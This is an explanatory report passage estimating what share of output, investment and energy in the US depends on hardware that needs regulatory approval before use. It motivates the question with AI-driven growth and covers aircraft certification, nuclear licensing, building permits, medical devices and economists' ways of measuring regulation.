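# How much output, investment and energy supply depends on hardware approval before use

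## What prior approval is and why its share of the economy matters

Prior approval is a legal requirement that a public authority, or a body acting for it, approve a piece of hardware before anyone sells, builds or operates it. Every modern economy contains goods that need prior approval, such as airliners, nuclear reactors and most buildings, and goods that don't, such as hammers. The proportion between them ordinarily interests mainly specialists, but artificial intelligence makes it matter more widely. If AI produced a large number of new machines, the proportion would affect how much of the economy had to wait for approval before using them.

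In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that productivity would keep stagnating, however good AI models became, unless political change removed the obstacles in large sectors. Dourado focused on large sectors because only they can move total productivity much. In housing the obstacle was land-use policy. In energy it was deployment, because anyone who wants to build a solar farm, nuclear plant, gas pipeline or mine can expect years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Transport was held back by, among other things, a ban on supersonic flight over the United States that was then 50 years old. In health care the obstacle was clinical trials, whose cost per patient had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 by one news outlet's count. The one industry Dourado felt sure AI would disrupt was media, which needs no environmental impact statements but makes up only perhaps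 2 percent of world output.

AI models have improved a great deal since then. That alone does not refute Dourado, whose argument about the big sectors never depended on AI being weak. But the argument needs to be more precise, because several of the obstacles on the list, such as estate agents' commissions and the high cost of building subways, have little to do with official approval. To estimate how much of the economy official approval could delay, we have to separate it from other things called regulation.

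### Five levels of control

Grabowski and Vernon (1979), in *The Impact of Regulation on Industrial Innovation*, distinguished premarket approval from mandatory standards, which a maker must meet without asking permission first, and from the control of profits and market entry, as with electric utilities. All of these can make a product more expensive or less profitable, but an approval rule also keeps a finished product off the market while a regulator decides whether to allow it. The 1976 US law on medical devices required the Food and Drug Administration to separate devices that needed approval before sale, including implants and life-sustaining equipment, from those for which standards or labelling would be enough.

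Hardware falls under one or more of five levels of control, here from the strictest to the loosest.

1. Design approval. An authority approves a design, after which the maker may build many copies. An airliner's type certificate is the standard case.
2. Project permit. An authority approves one installation at one place. A warehouse needs a building permit, and a second warehouse from the same drawings needs another.
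3. Third-party certification. An accredited private body tests and approves the product because the law, or buyers and insurers, insist on it. The maker of a new kind of wall panel can take it to the ICC Evaluation Service, which the International Code Council's *Legal Aspects, Permits and Inspections* describes. The service writes acceptance criteria, evaluates the panel against them and issues a report on which a local building official can rely.
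4. Self-declaration. The maker states that the product meets the rules and sells it, and authorities may check afterwards. Most factory lathes sold in the European Union carry a CE mark that the manufacturer puts on without asking anyone.
5. No check. A hammer goes on sale in the United States without an approval or a formal declaration, though its maker can still face a recall or a lawsuit.

An agency's jurisdiction can far exceed what it checks. When Grabowski and Vernon wrote, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had authority over some 10,000 to 12,000 products with about $750 billion in annual sales, but it had set mandatory standards for only a handful, such as bicycles, matchbooks and swimming-pool slides. Those figures are nearly half a century old and don't show the present proportion.

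Design approvals and project permits are both forms of prior approval. Third-party certification also counts if the law requires a private body's certificate before sale, but not if only buyers or insurers ask for it. The ranking is rough because it reflects only who has to consent and how early. A permit for a garage, for example, is a smaller matter than private certification of a complicated machine. Because the levels differ so much in weight, two counts are useful. A narrow count covers only hardware under case-by-case design approval or facility licensing, such as aircraft, reactors and high-risk medical devices. A wide count adds everything that needs a project permit, including ordinary buildings, power plants and pipelines.

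### How an aircraft, a reactor and a building get their approval

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases of certification. The company first presents the aircraft and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the aircraft must satisfy, and writes special conditions for novel features where needed. Next, the company proposes how it will show compliance with each regulation, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. While the company prepares its factory, the FAA audits the quality system there. In the next phase, the most demanding, FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flight tests. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate for it and, in the last phase, a production certificate that authorises the company to manufacture it in quantity. Each finished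 aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. The law also lets the agency delegate some tasks to qualified people at the manufacturer, who act on its behalf. The FAA denies that this lets companies certify their own aircraft, and it stays directly involved in testing novel features. A large influx of unfamiliar designs would therefore add to the work that the agency is least willing to delegate.

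The FAA says that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and that amending a type certificate to cover a major change to an existing aircraft typically takes three to five. Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to the previous generation of the 737, and received approval in March 2017. These periods overstate the delay caused by the rules alone, because the company spends much of the time finishing the design, building prototypes and correcting faults, and would have to do a good deal of this under any rules.

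According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's staff review a reactor's site, including its geology, water and surrounding population; the plant's design and likely behaviour in hypothetical accidents; the applicant's competence to run it; the radioactive discharges; and the emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, gives a second opinion. The process also includes an environmental review, and a public hearing before a construction permit is issued.

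All the reactors operating when the NRC wrote the backgrounder had gone through the older procedure, which requires a construction permit before building and an operating licence before running the plant. An alternative dating from 1989 combines the two in one licence, but the Commission must still verify, before operation starts, that the finished plant has passed the tests named in the licence. Developers can settle some questions in advance. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years without naming a reactor, and a design certification approves a standard design for 15 years. A later applicant can cite both, and nobody can then reopen the issues they resolved. Each plant still needs its own licence, so in this respect a certified reactor design does less for its owner than an airliner's type certificate.

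The nuclear approval procedure is changing fast. In March 2026 the NRC added an optional route, Part 53, so that developers of unconventional reactors need not seek exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones (NRC, 2026). In November the agency announced that it would focus its advisory committee on safety-significant matters such as first-of-a-kind designs (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

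Reviews have also become quicker. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the NRC reviewed a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 14 months, four fewer than scheduled. The agency kept to its 18-month schedule for Long Mott, a plant of four small gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. For that plant it issued an environmental assessment with a finding of no significant impact, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), whereas the backgrounder describes a full impact statement. Both projects have only a construction permit and still need an operating licence. Neither owner was ready to start when the NRC finished its review. The Tennessee Valley Authority had announced no construction date and was still negotiating over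 who would bear the costs. Dow expected to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and to start the reactors early in the next decade, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

Local building departments issue building permits. Most American building codes are based on models from the International Code Council, which states, counties and cities adopt as law, often with amendments. The *2021 International Building Code* (International Code Council, 2021) lists structural strength, safe exits, fire protection, sanitation, ventilation and energy conservation among its purposes. The owner submits drawings, which in most states a licensed architect or engineer must prepare. A plans examiner in the building department checks them against the code and returns them if they don't comply. Once they do, the department issues the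 permit and work can begin. Inspectors visit during the work, and at the end the department issues a certificate of occupancy, which is required before the public may use the building.

Building permits cover more than the construction of buildings. The rule in Richmond, Rhode Island's *Permit Requirements and Exemptions* (2025), which follows the usual wording, applies to anyone who intends to construct, enlarge, alter, repair or demolish a structure, or to install or replace an electrical, gas, mechanical or plumbing system that the code regulates. A new boiler can therefore need a permit even if the walls around it stay as they are. Small jobs such as painting, low retaining walls and storage sheds under 120 square feet need no permit, according to the International Code Council's guide, but must still comply with the code. A building official may also approve a material or design that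 the code does not cover, such as a building made of shipping containers, after judging it at least equivalent to what the code requires in strength, fire resistance and safety. But the official must judge each project separately, and the model code changes only every three years.

### Three ways to measure an economy

The share of the economy that prior approval covers depends on which total it is measured against. Gross output is the total sales of all industries, including what firms sell to each other. An industry's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other industries, and the value added of all industries sums to gross domestic product (GDP). Fixed investment is spending on structures, equipment and intellectual property, such as software, that will be used for more than a year. It excludes purchases of shares and bonds.

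Take an economy in which only three firms produce anything. A parts maker sells $60 million of parts to an aircraft maker, which uses them to build one airliner and sells it to an airline for $100 million. A bakery sells $100 million of bread to households. For simplicity, the parts maker and the bakery buy nothing from other firms. Gross output is $260 million. Value added is $60 million at the parts maker, $40 million at the aircraft maker and $100 million at the bakery, so GDP is $200 million. Counting final purchases gives the same total: $100 million of bread, which is consumption, and a $100 million airliner, which is fixed investment. Now suppose that only the airliner needs approval.

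| Measure | Whole economy | Aircraft maker or airliner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added (GDP) | $200 million | $40 million | 20% |
| Gross output | $260 million | $100 million | 38% |
| Fixed investment | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |

All three percentages describe the same aircraft. The first is the share of the year's income that arises in the firm that needs the approval. The second is higher because gross output counts the parts twice, once when the parts maker sells them and again in the price of the airliner. The third is the share of the economy's new equipment that an authority had to approve. It is the highest because investment excludes goods such as bread, which need no type certificate.

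Even the 20 percent figure depends on which activities are counted. If the parts maker has no other customer, an FAA refusal would idle it too, and 50 percent of GDP would be at stake. The airline's ticket sales next year will also depend on an approved machine, although the airline manufactures nothing. Economists who have measured the regulated part of an economy have drawn these boundaries in different places, so their totals differ. Investment deserves particular attention in a question about growth because new machines and structures mostly enter the economy through it.

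### Covered and exposed shares

The covered share, as used here, is the part of output, investment or energy that has passed through prior approval at some time. A smaller part of it, the exposed share, needs a new approval before it can grow or change. The value of an airliner built today under an old type certificate belongs to the covered share, but the design needs no new approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration* (2024), a type certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date, so the manufacturer can go on building the same aircraft for decades.

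For aircraft, the approval required depends on how much the design changes. *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires a new application when the FAA finds a change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that it must investigate the aircraft's compliance almost from the start. Lesser changes can be approved as amendments to the existing certificate, though major ones still take years. The 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, was approved only in October 2026, after years of delays (Vasile, 2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*), and the first deliveries are due in 2027. Boeing (2026) counted nearly 1,000 test flights in the programme. Customers had 1,555 of the aircraft on order, according to the company figure in Airways Magazine's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. In the meantime,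 Boeing delivered smaller versions of the MAX under approvals it already held. All of these aircraft are covered, but until October only the 737-10 was exposed. The size of its order book shows that exposure can be considerable even for a larger version of an aircraft already in service.

A project permit covers only the project it was issued for. Residents of a house built in 1990 with a certificate of occupancy can live there for another generation without further approval from the building department, but a second house needs its own permit. Likewise, a developer who wants to build twice as many warehouses needs twice as many permits. By contrast, a manufacturer that wants to double its output of an approved airliner needs no new type certificate, though the FAA will want to examine any new factory. Exposure to prior approval therefore depends mostly on novelty where regulators approve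 designs, and on quantity where they permit individual projects.

The exposed share therefore depends on how an industry grows. If aircraft production rose by half, very little of the increase would wait for design approval if it came from existing models, but nearly all of it would if it came from airframes newly designed by AI. Statistics on present output can support a fairly direct estimate of the covered share, but estimating the exposed share also requires an assumption about the kind of growth to come. Rapid growth in new machines is close to the worst case, because it combines new designs with a need for new factories to make them and new power plants to run them.

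### The argument in five premises

Confined to prior approval and spelled out, the worry that Dourado raised becomes an argument with five premises:

1. A given share of the economy consists of hardware that needs prior approval.
2. Approval is slow compared with the speed at which AI would let firms design and make new hardware.
3. Buyers and builders cannot go round the requirement, for example by choosing a product that needs no approval or by building in another country.
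4. The rest of the economy cannot make up for the growth that the waiting part fails to deliver.
5. The rules do not change, and the authorities do not work faster.

The conclusion is that approval holds growth back in proportion to the share.

Let *g* be the rate at which every industry would grow if nothing had to wait for approval, and let *s* be the share of GDP that cannot grow until an authority consents. The economy then grows at (1 − *s*) × *g*. If *g* is 10 percent a year and *s* is 20 percent, the economy grows 8 percent a year. The right value for *s* is the exposed share, which leaves out any covered output that can expand under approvals already in hand. If half of a 20 percent covered share could expand that way, *s* would be 10 percent and growth would be 9 percent. Using the covered share instead would put the lost growth at 2 percentage points rather than 1.

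The formula also relies on the fourth premise when it simply adds the waiting part to the rest. The loss may be smaller than the share if people can easily spend their money on other things. It may be larger if the waiting part supplies something the rest cannot do without. For example, a new data centre with no power connection produces nothing, however small a part of GDP the missing power plant would have been.

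On the second premise, Long Mott and Clinch River show that a project can be slow for reasons other than its approval. A faster permit saves little time when the owner has yet to decide whether to build. The fifth premise no longer holds for American reactors, because the NRC has rewritten its procedures within a year. But nuclear licensing is federal, so one agency can change it for the whole country. Building departments answer to thousands of separate local governments, and an equally broad reform would need the agreement of a great many of them, or of the states above them.

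## How economists have measured the regulated part of an economy

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of an economy that consists of hardware needing approval before use. Official statistics sort output by industry and product, not by the legal procedure a product went through, so estimating the share requires matching laws to statistical categories by hand. Economists have measured other kinds of regulation by adding up the industries whose prices the government controls, the sums that firms spend on compliance, the restrictive words in the federal code and the value of imports that face official requirements. None of these totals can substitute for an estimate of hardware that needs approval, but the methods are useful because they deal with problems that also arise in counting it.

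### Industries under price and entry control

The closest precedent is a table in *An End to Economic Regulation?* (2003) by Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution. The table lists ten American industries in which the government controlled prices or market entry in 1975, shows which of them it still controlled in 2001, and gives each one's share of GDP.

| Industry | Regulated in 1975 (% of 1999 GDP) | Regulated in 2001 (% of 1999 GDP) |
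|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.89 | 0 |
| Railroads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trucking | 1.25 | 0 |
| Air transport | 1.02 | 0 |
| Pipelines | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Electricity | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Telecommunications | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Radio and television | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Banks and other deposit-takers | 3.28 | 0 |
| Insurance | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Total | 11.52 | 3.43 |

By this count, the regulated part of the economy shrank by about 70 percent. Both columns use the industries' shares in 1999, so the 11.5 percent is the share of the 1999 economy that the rules of 1975 would have covered. The fall therefore reflects only changes in the rules, not the growth or decline of the industries themselves.

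Some of the entries are judgements. By 2001 the government had freed long-distance calls, telephone equipment and cable television, but it still regulated local telephone service and broadcasting heavily. Crandall therefore assumed, "rather arbitrarily", that half of the communications sector was free. Counting all of telecommunications and broadcasting as regulated would have made the 2001 total 4.8 percent, and counting none of it would have made the total 2.0 percent. The treatment of banks affects the total more. Crandall counted no banking as regulated in 2001 because the government no longer controlled banks' interest rates or their entry into the market, although it still supervised their solvency. Counting solvency rules as regulation would have raised the total to 6.7 percent, nearly double the published figure.

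The table covers economic regulation, which *Economic Regulation* (Joskow, Noll and colleagues, 1994) defines as the control of profits, prices and access to a market. The book contrasts this with social regulation, which deals with pollution, product and workplace safety, and protecting buyers from fraud or incompetence. Crandall deliberately left out social regulation, which includes airliner certification and reactor safety reviews.

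As a result, the table can overstate or understate the extent of hardware approval. It gives air transport a zero for 2001, yet an airline still cannot fly an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. Winston (1998), in *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation*, points out that deregulated firms remain subject to safety rules. The last federal controls on air fares and routes ended in 1983, but in 1996 the authorities temporarily grounded the low-cost airline Valujet by suspending its licence over safety concerns.

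Banks and insurers make up more than a third of the 1975 total, although loans and insurance policies are not hardware. Aircraft manufacturing, medical devices and construction are not on the list. The two kinds of regulation overlap in electricity and pipelines, which together come to 1.26 percent of GDP. But if a state stopped setting electricity prices, its power plants would still need permits.

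Price control also applies year after year, to every unit of electricity a utility sells. Prior approval happens before hardware is used, and much of the hardware in a covered share was approved long ago.

### What happens when health and safety rules are added

Social regulation grew almost without interruption while economic regulation shrank. Joskow and colleagues describe how the Clean Air Act of 1970 began five years of new laws on workplace safety, water quality, consumer products and the environmental effects of federally approved construction, just before Congress and the agencies started to dismantle older controls on transport, energy and finance. Winston and Crandall (1994), in *Explaining Regulatory Policy*, estimated that deregulation had freed about $600 billion of output, at least partially, from economic regulation. A count confined to controls on prices and market entry would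 therefore have shown regulation shrinking while manufacturers faced more and more rules about what they could build.

Adding the two kinds together produces a useless measure. A review of American regulation by the OECD (1999), an organisation of mostly rich countries, noted that federal rules affected virtually every person and business in the country. A bakery has to follow workplace safety rules, so a count that includes social regulation has to include the bakery. The regulated share of the economy would then be close to 100 percent whether the rules were strict or lax.

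One solution is to count only the industries that the rules affect heavily. In an earlier paper on the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, Crandall showed that a group of industries, mainly paper, chemicals, oil refining and metals, produced about 15 percent of the value added in manufacturing but accounted for 65 percent of manufacturers' capital spending on pollution control from 1973 to 1977. Environmental rules therefore covered about a seventh of manufacturing if only the heavily affected industries are counted, and all of it if every industry subject to the rules is counted. The data don't determine which count is right. Prior approval is easier to count in this respect, because in most cases a maker either has to obtain consent or doesn't.

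Another approach is to add up what the rules cost. Winston and Crandall put the cost to business of complying with economic and social regulation at more than $500 billion in 1992. The OECD cited estimates of the direct costs and the value of the benefits of federal rules that ranged from 4 to 10 percent of GDP. These figures don't measure the share of the economy under regulation. If a $10 million warehouse needs a building permit, and the fees and paperwork come to $100,000, the cost of compliance is only 1 percent of the project even though the permit covers all of it. Compliance costs are also a poor measure of delay. A company that waits a year for a decision may spend little on the application during that year, and its largest loss may be the sales it didn't make.

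Even the spending is hard to measure. Crandall's earlier paper gives the example of a new steel mill with pipes that capture its exhaust gases. The pipes reduce pollution but also save energy, and there is no obvious rule for deciding how much of their cost to attribute to regulation. Rebuilding a coke oven reduces emissions to the outside air and also protects workers, so a company could report the same spending as both pollution control and worker safety. Adding up spending by programme rather than by project would then count it twice.

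In the same paper, Crandall found that federal rules tended to be stricter for new plants and products than for existing ones, which bears directly on the exposed share. The Environmental Protection Agency had to set "best available control technology" standards for all new stationary sources of air pollution, while existing sources often escaped regulation altogether. Car safety standards applied to new cars and not to used ones. New chemicals required notification and testing before they went on the market, but the agency lacked the resources to examine all the old ones as thoroughly. One of the reasons Crandall gave is that existing factories, unlike unbuilt ones, have owners and workers who can lobby.

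Crandall offered these cases as examples and did not claim to have measured how common the bias was. If the bias is common, an industry average will understate what a newcomer faces. Price and entry controls could also hold back new hardware. When an agency had to license new facilities, existing firms could oppose the application, and Crandall lists larger freight cars, larger commuter aircraft and business satellite systems among the things these proceedings delayed. The 1975 column of the later table therefore gives some information about obstacles to hardware, but of a kind that had largely disappeared by 2001.

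### Counting restrictive words

RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, measures the text of the rules instead of classing industries as regulated or unregulated. Davies (2014), in *Regulation and Productivity*, describes an early version. It counts five words and phrases in the Code of Federal Regulations: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". It assigns the counts to the industries to which the rules apply. The data that Davies used cover 96 industries for each year from 1997 to 2010.

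Earlier researchers counted pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of new rules. But an agency has to publish more pages to repeal a rule, so deregulation makes the Register longer. The Code of Federal Regulations contains only the rules in force. Counting binding words instead of pages also gives less weight to rules that are merely long-winded.

The index averaged 6,139 across all industries and years. For oil and gas extraction in 2010 it was 35,580, or 5.8 times the average, while Crandall's table lists the same industry as zero in 2001. Both can be right because the government had stopped setting oil and gas prices but was still writing rules on extraction. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Growth Potential of Deregulation*, the number of restrictive words rose by 107 percent between 1975 and 2016, whereas Crandall's share fell by 70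 percent between 1975 and 2001.

Economists can use word counts to rank industries and track change over time. Davies used them to compare growth and found that from 1997 to 2010, output per hour rose by 64 percent in the least regulated industries and by 34 percent in the most regulated. Industries differ in many other ways that affect productivity, so the comparison doesn't establish that the rules caused the gap.

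More basically, a count of restrictive words can't be converted into a share of the economy, because no number of words corresponds to full coverage. An industry with 35,580 restrictive words is not 5.8 times as covered as one with 6,139. The count also doesn't distinguish a duty to keep records from a duty to obtain consent. A rule that nobody may operate a reactor without a licence contains one restriction but covers every reactor in the country. Davies makes a similar point about strictness, noting that a rule requiring an extended warranty on every new car would be about as long as one requiring every new car to travel 40 miles on a gallon, but the second could force manufacturers to redesign the car.

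The index also excludes much prior approval because the Code contains only federal rules. It barely counts building permits, which rest on state and local codes.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Growth* (Broughel and Hahn, 2020) surveys the peer-reviewed research and finds that it relies mostly on World Bank or OECD measures, which generally score how restrictive or burdensome a country's rules are. One country may score higher than another only because it takes longer to grant consent, even if both require consent for the same proportion of their hardware.

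### Weighting products by their value

Trade economists have come closer to the right formula. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, collects the official requirements, other than tariffs, that countries impose on imports. Among them are technical barriers to trade, such as product standards, labelling rules and compulsory tests. Two summary measures show how much trade the requirements affect. The frequency index is the proportion of imported products to which at least one requirement applies. The coverage ratio weights each product by the value of its imports:

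*C* = Σ *DᵢVᵢ* ÷ Σ *Vᵢ*

Here *Vᵢ* is the value of imports of product *i*, and *Dᵢ* is 1 if at least one requirement applies to it and 0 if none does. A worked example of UNCTAD's has a country with four flows of imports:

| Imports | Value | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Product 1 from country B | 10 | 2 |
| Product 2 from country B | 20 | 1 |
| Product 3 from country D | 50 | 0 |
| Product 3 from country E | 20 | 1 |

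Three of the four flows face a requirement, so the frequency index is 0.75. Their combined value is 50 out of 100, so the coverage ratio is 0.50. The coverage ratio is lower because the largest flow faces no requirement. Product 1 faces two requirements, but its value enters the ratio only once. UNCTAD reports the average number of requirements per flow separately as a prevalence score, which here is four requirements divided by four flows, or 1.

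India Business & Trade's *Non-tariff measures* gives a worldwide average frequency index of 43 percent for imports and an average coverage ratio of 72 percent, calculated from UNCTAD's database. The article gives no year for the figures. They include every type of requirement, from food hygiene to quotas, so they cannot serve as estimates for technical barriers alone, although UNCTAD found these to be the most frequent type in its data for 109 countries. Because the coverage ratio is higher than the frequency index, products that face requirements must on average have larger import values than products that don't, which a count of products alone would not show.

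Only some technical barriers resemble prior approval. UNCTAD's classification groups checks that a product meets the rules under code B8, "conformity assessment", with separate entries for product registration (B81), testing (B82), certification (B83), inspection (B84) and traceability (B85). Registration and certification are the closest to prior approval. Testing is more doubtful, since a country may accept a maker's own test results. Labelling rules and quality standards have other codes, and they can apply without anyone having approved the product.

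UNCTAD provides precomputed frequency indexes, coverage ratios and prevalence scores for download. A coverage ratio restricted to registration and certification would be the nearest international equivalent of a covered share for traded goods. It would still miss most of what matters for industrial growth, because warehouses, pipelines and power plants are not imported as finished goods. It also would not show whether the importing country had approved a machine's design once or required a new certificate for each shipment.

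The formula also misses any product that a rule keeps out of the country altogether, because the product's import value is zero. A country could therefore lower its coverage ratio by making a requirement impossible to meet. Any measure of the covered share of an economy has the same weakness. It includes the airliners that regulators approved, but not the supersonic ones that nobody built because they could not fly over land. A small share can mean that few products need approval, or that approval requirements have kept such products from being built or sold.

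### "Regulated" and "approved before sale"

Agencies' own figures can also overstate how much spending depends on approval. The Food and Drug Administration has long said that the products it regulates account for about 20 cents of every dollar American consumers spend. But much of this spending is on food, and a bakery does not need the agency's approval to sell a new kind of loaf. Most cosmetics do not need approval before sale either. Prescription drugs generally do, but they are not hardware. That leaves medical devices, and the law reserves the full approval process for the minority with the highest risks.

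The statement accurately describes the agency's jurisdiction, but like the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over thousands of products, it does not measure approval. The 20 percent is a share of consumer spending, which includes the margins of shops and wholesalers and excludes business investment. It therefore does not equal 20 percent of GDP, and it does not show what proportion of new machinery an authority has approved.

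### Rules for counting approved hardware

With the import value replaced by whichever total is of interest, UNCTAD's formula becomes a formula for the covered share:

covered share = Σ *aᵢVᵢ* ÷ Σ *Vᵢ*

*Vᵢ* is the value of category *i* in the chosen total, such as value added or fixed investment, and *aᵢ* is the fraction of that value that has passed through prior approval. UNCTAD's *Dᵢ* can only be 0 or 1, but *aᵢ* needs to be a fraction because official statistics put approved and unapproved hardware in the same category. If a country invests $50 billion in medical equipment, and $10 billion of that goes to devices that needed design approval, the fraction is 0.2. Crandall in effect assigns telecommunications a fraction of 0.5. When the true value is unknown, an analyst can follow Crandall's example by stating the assumed fraction and calculating how much the total changes under the extreme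 alternatives.

Each category needs one fraction for the narrow count and another for the wide count, which also includes project permits. An ordinary office block has a fraction of 0 in the narrow count and 1 in the wide count, while a nuclear reactor has 1 in both.

A nuclear plant may use a certified reactor design, hold a federal licence and need local permits for some of its buildings, but its value should be counted only once. The value that needs at least one of two kinds of approval is the sum of the values under each, minus the value under both. For example, in an economy that invests $100 billion, $20 billion might need design approval or a facility licence and $50 billion might need a project permit, with $10 billion included in both figures. The narrow count, which excludes project permits, is then 20 percent, and the wide count, which includes them, is 60 percent. Simple addition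 would give 70 percent because it counts the $10 billion twice, the same error as reporting one coke oven under two programmes. The number of approvals a project needs is still worth knowing because it affects the delay, but it must be reported separately, like UNCTAD's prevalence score.

**Summing value added and spending counts some output twice.** In the three-firm economy described earlier, GDP was $200 million and the aircraft maker added $40 million of value to an airliner that sold for $100 million. That price already includes the $40 million. Adding the two would give $140 million of approved hardware, or 70 percent of GDP, when the aircraft and all its parts account for only 50 percent. The same mistake is easy to make with construction. The industry's value added excludes the steel and timber that builders buy, while spending on structures includes both those materials and the builders'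 own contribution, so the sum counts that contribution twice.

Imports are another reason to keep the measures separate, because they can make the regulated shares of output and investment differ widely even when both are correct. If an American hospital buys a German scanner, the purchase counts as American investment, but the value added in manufacturing it counts toward German output. A country that imported all its aircraft would have no aircraft industry to include in a share of value added, but every airliner its airlines bought would still need approval.

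The output count includes the production of approved hardware but not the income of businesses that use it. For example, it includes the manufacture of an aircraft and the construction of an office tower that needs a certificate of occupancy, but not the airline's ticket sales or the fees of a law firm in the tower. Including users' income would bring in nearly every business that occupies a building, and the share would again approach 100 percent. Energy supply needs a separate measure, which is the share of energy produced by installations that needed a licence or permit. This share is based on physical units of energy, so it cannot be added to a percentage of GDP.

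## Products approved before sale and their share of output

Design approval applies almost entirely to manufactured goods, so the size of manufacturing limits how much output such approval can cover. American factories produced 10.2 percent of GDP in 2023, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). The National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing in the United States* gives 9.5 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Nearly half of the 2023 output was food, chemicals, fuel and other nondurable goods. Durable goods, which include almost all machines, vehicles and instruments, made up 5.5 percent of GDP that year, and only some of them need approval before sale.

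The industry shares published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) add up to GDP, but BEA rounds them to a tenth of a percentage point and warns that its most detailed figures are of much lower quality than its broader totals. The Federal Reserve publishes a finer breakdown that, for example, separates civil from military aircraft. Its amounts tend to be larger because they still include services that manufacturers buy, such as advertising. For motor vehicles and parts in 2022, the Federal Reserve's *Source and Description Tables* (2025) give $231 billion of value added, while BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) gives $167 billion. Mixing the two in one sum would be an error, so it is safer to take an industry's size from BEA and use the Federal Reserve's figures only to divide it into parts.

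### Aircraft

Aircraft, engines and propellers each need their own type certificate, and most replacement parts also need FAA approval. The main exceptions are home-built aircraft and light-sport aircraft. Makers of light-sport aircraft declare that the design meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted. A July 2025 FAA rule removed the category's weight limit, which was 1,320 pounds for most models, and opened the category to aeroplanes with up to four seats from July 2026. Some small designs that used to need FAA approval can now be sold on the maker's declaration, though each aircraft still needs an airworthiness certificate.

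The Bureau of Economic Analysis does not publish a figure for civil aircraft alone, but it puts the value added of aerospace, shipbuilding, railway equipment and similar industries at $197.3 billion in 2024. Aerospace made up 72 percent of that group in the Federal Reserve's figures for 2022. If that share held in 2024, aerospace added about $142 billion, or 0.49 percent of a GDP of roughly $29.3 trillion.

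Much of the aerospace industry supplies the armed forces. The Federal Reserve assigns 26 percent of the industry's value added to civil aircraft and equipment, and 43 percent to military aircraft and equipment, missiles and spacecraft. The remaining 31 percent is aircraft parts, which it does not split between civil and military. Civil aircraft therefore account for 0.13 percent of GDP if none of the parts are civil, and 0.28 percent if all are.

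Trade figures suggest that the value is near the top of this range. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Exports of goods* (2026) puts exports of civil aircraft, engines and parts at $124.5 billion in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* (2025) puts the entire aerospace industry's output that year, including military work, at $183.9 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because exports can include used aircraft and imported parts. Still, such large exports would be hard to explain if only a quarter of the industry were civil. A reasonable working estimate is 0.25 percent of GDP.

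The estimate leaves out military aircraft because the armed forces approve them as the customer, not as an outside regulator. It also covers a weak year for aircraft production. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production* (2026) index for aircraft and parts rose from 79.1 in 2024 to 90.8 in 2025. That increase would add about 0.03 percentage points to the share if aircraft prices moved in line with other prices.

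The industry would look larger if measured by sales instead of value added. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) puts the 2024 value added of completed civil aircraft at $23.8 billion and their gross value at $48.9 billion.

### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what the agency requires before a device can be sold. A device in the highest class, such as a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve, generally needs premarket approval. Its maker has to submit evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

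Most devices in the middle class, such as infusion pumps, need only clearance, often called a 510(k) after the section of the law. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This means the new device has the same intended use, and either the same technology or different technology that raises no different questions about safety and effectiveness. Most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages and tongue depressors, are exempt from review, though their makers generally must still register with the agency.

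Devices cleared by the FDA belong in the narrow count because their makers may not sell them until the agency agrees. Clearance is a lighter test than approval, and the FDA avoids calling cleared devices "approved".

A device with no predecessor cannot use the clearance route. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request a De Novo classification, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence. Once the FDA has granted the request, later makers can seek clearance by comparing their devices with that one. The first device of a new kind therefore faces a more demanding review than similar devices that follow. In February 2026, the FDA aligned its rules for device factories with an international quality standard, but it kept these routes to market.

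Medical equipment and supplies made up 0.3 percent of GDP in 2023. This category excludes electromedical devices such as pacemakers and ultrasound scanners, which official statistics count as instruments. The instruments group made up 0.5 percent of GDP, and the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2023) puts electromedical devices at 23 percent of the group's value added. Including them brings the device industry to about 0.41 percent of GDP.

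BEA's figure of 0.3 percent of GDP for medical equipment and supplies may be slightly too high. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025) puts the industry's value added at $63.3 billion in 2022, or about 0.24 percent of GDP. The Federal Reserve's figures usually exceed BEA's, so BEA's 0.3 percent was probably rounded up from about 0.25 percent.

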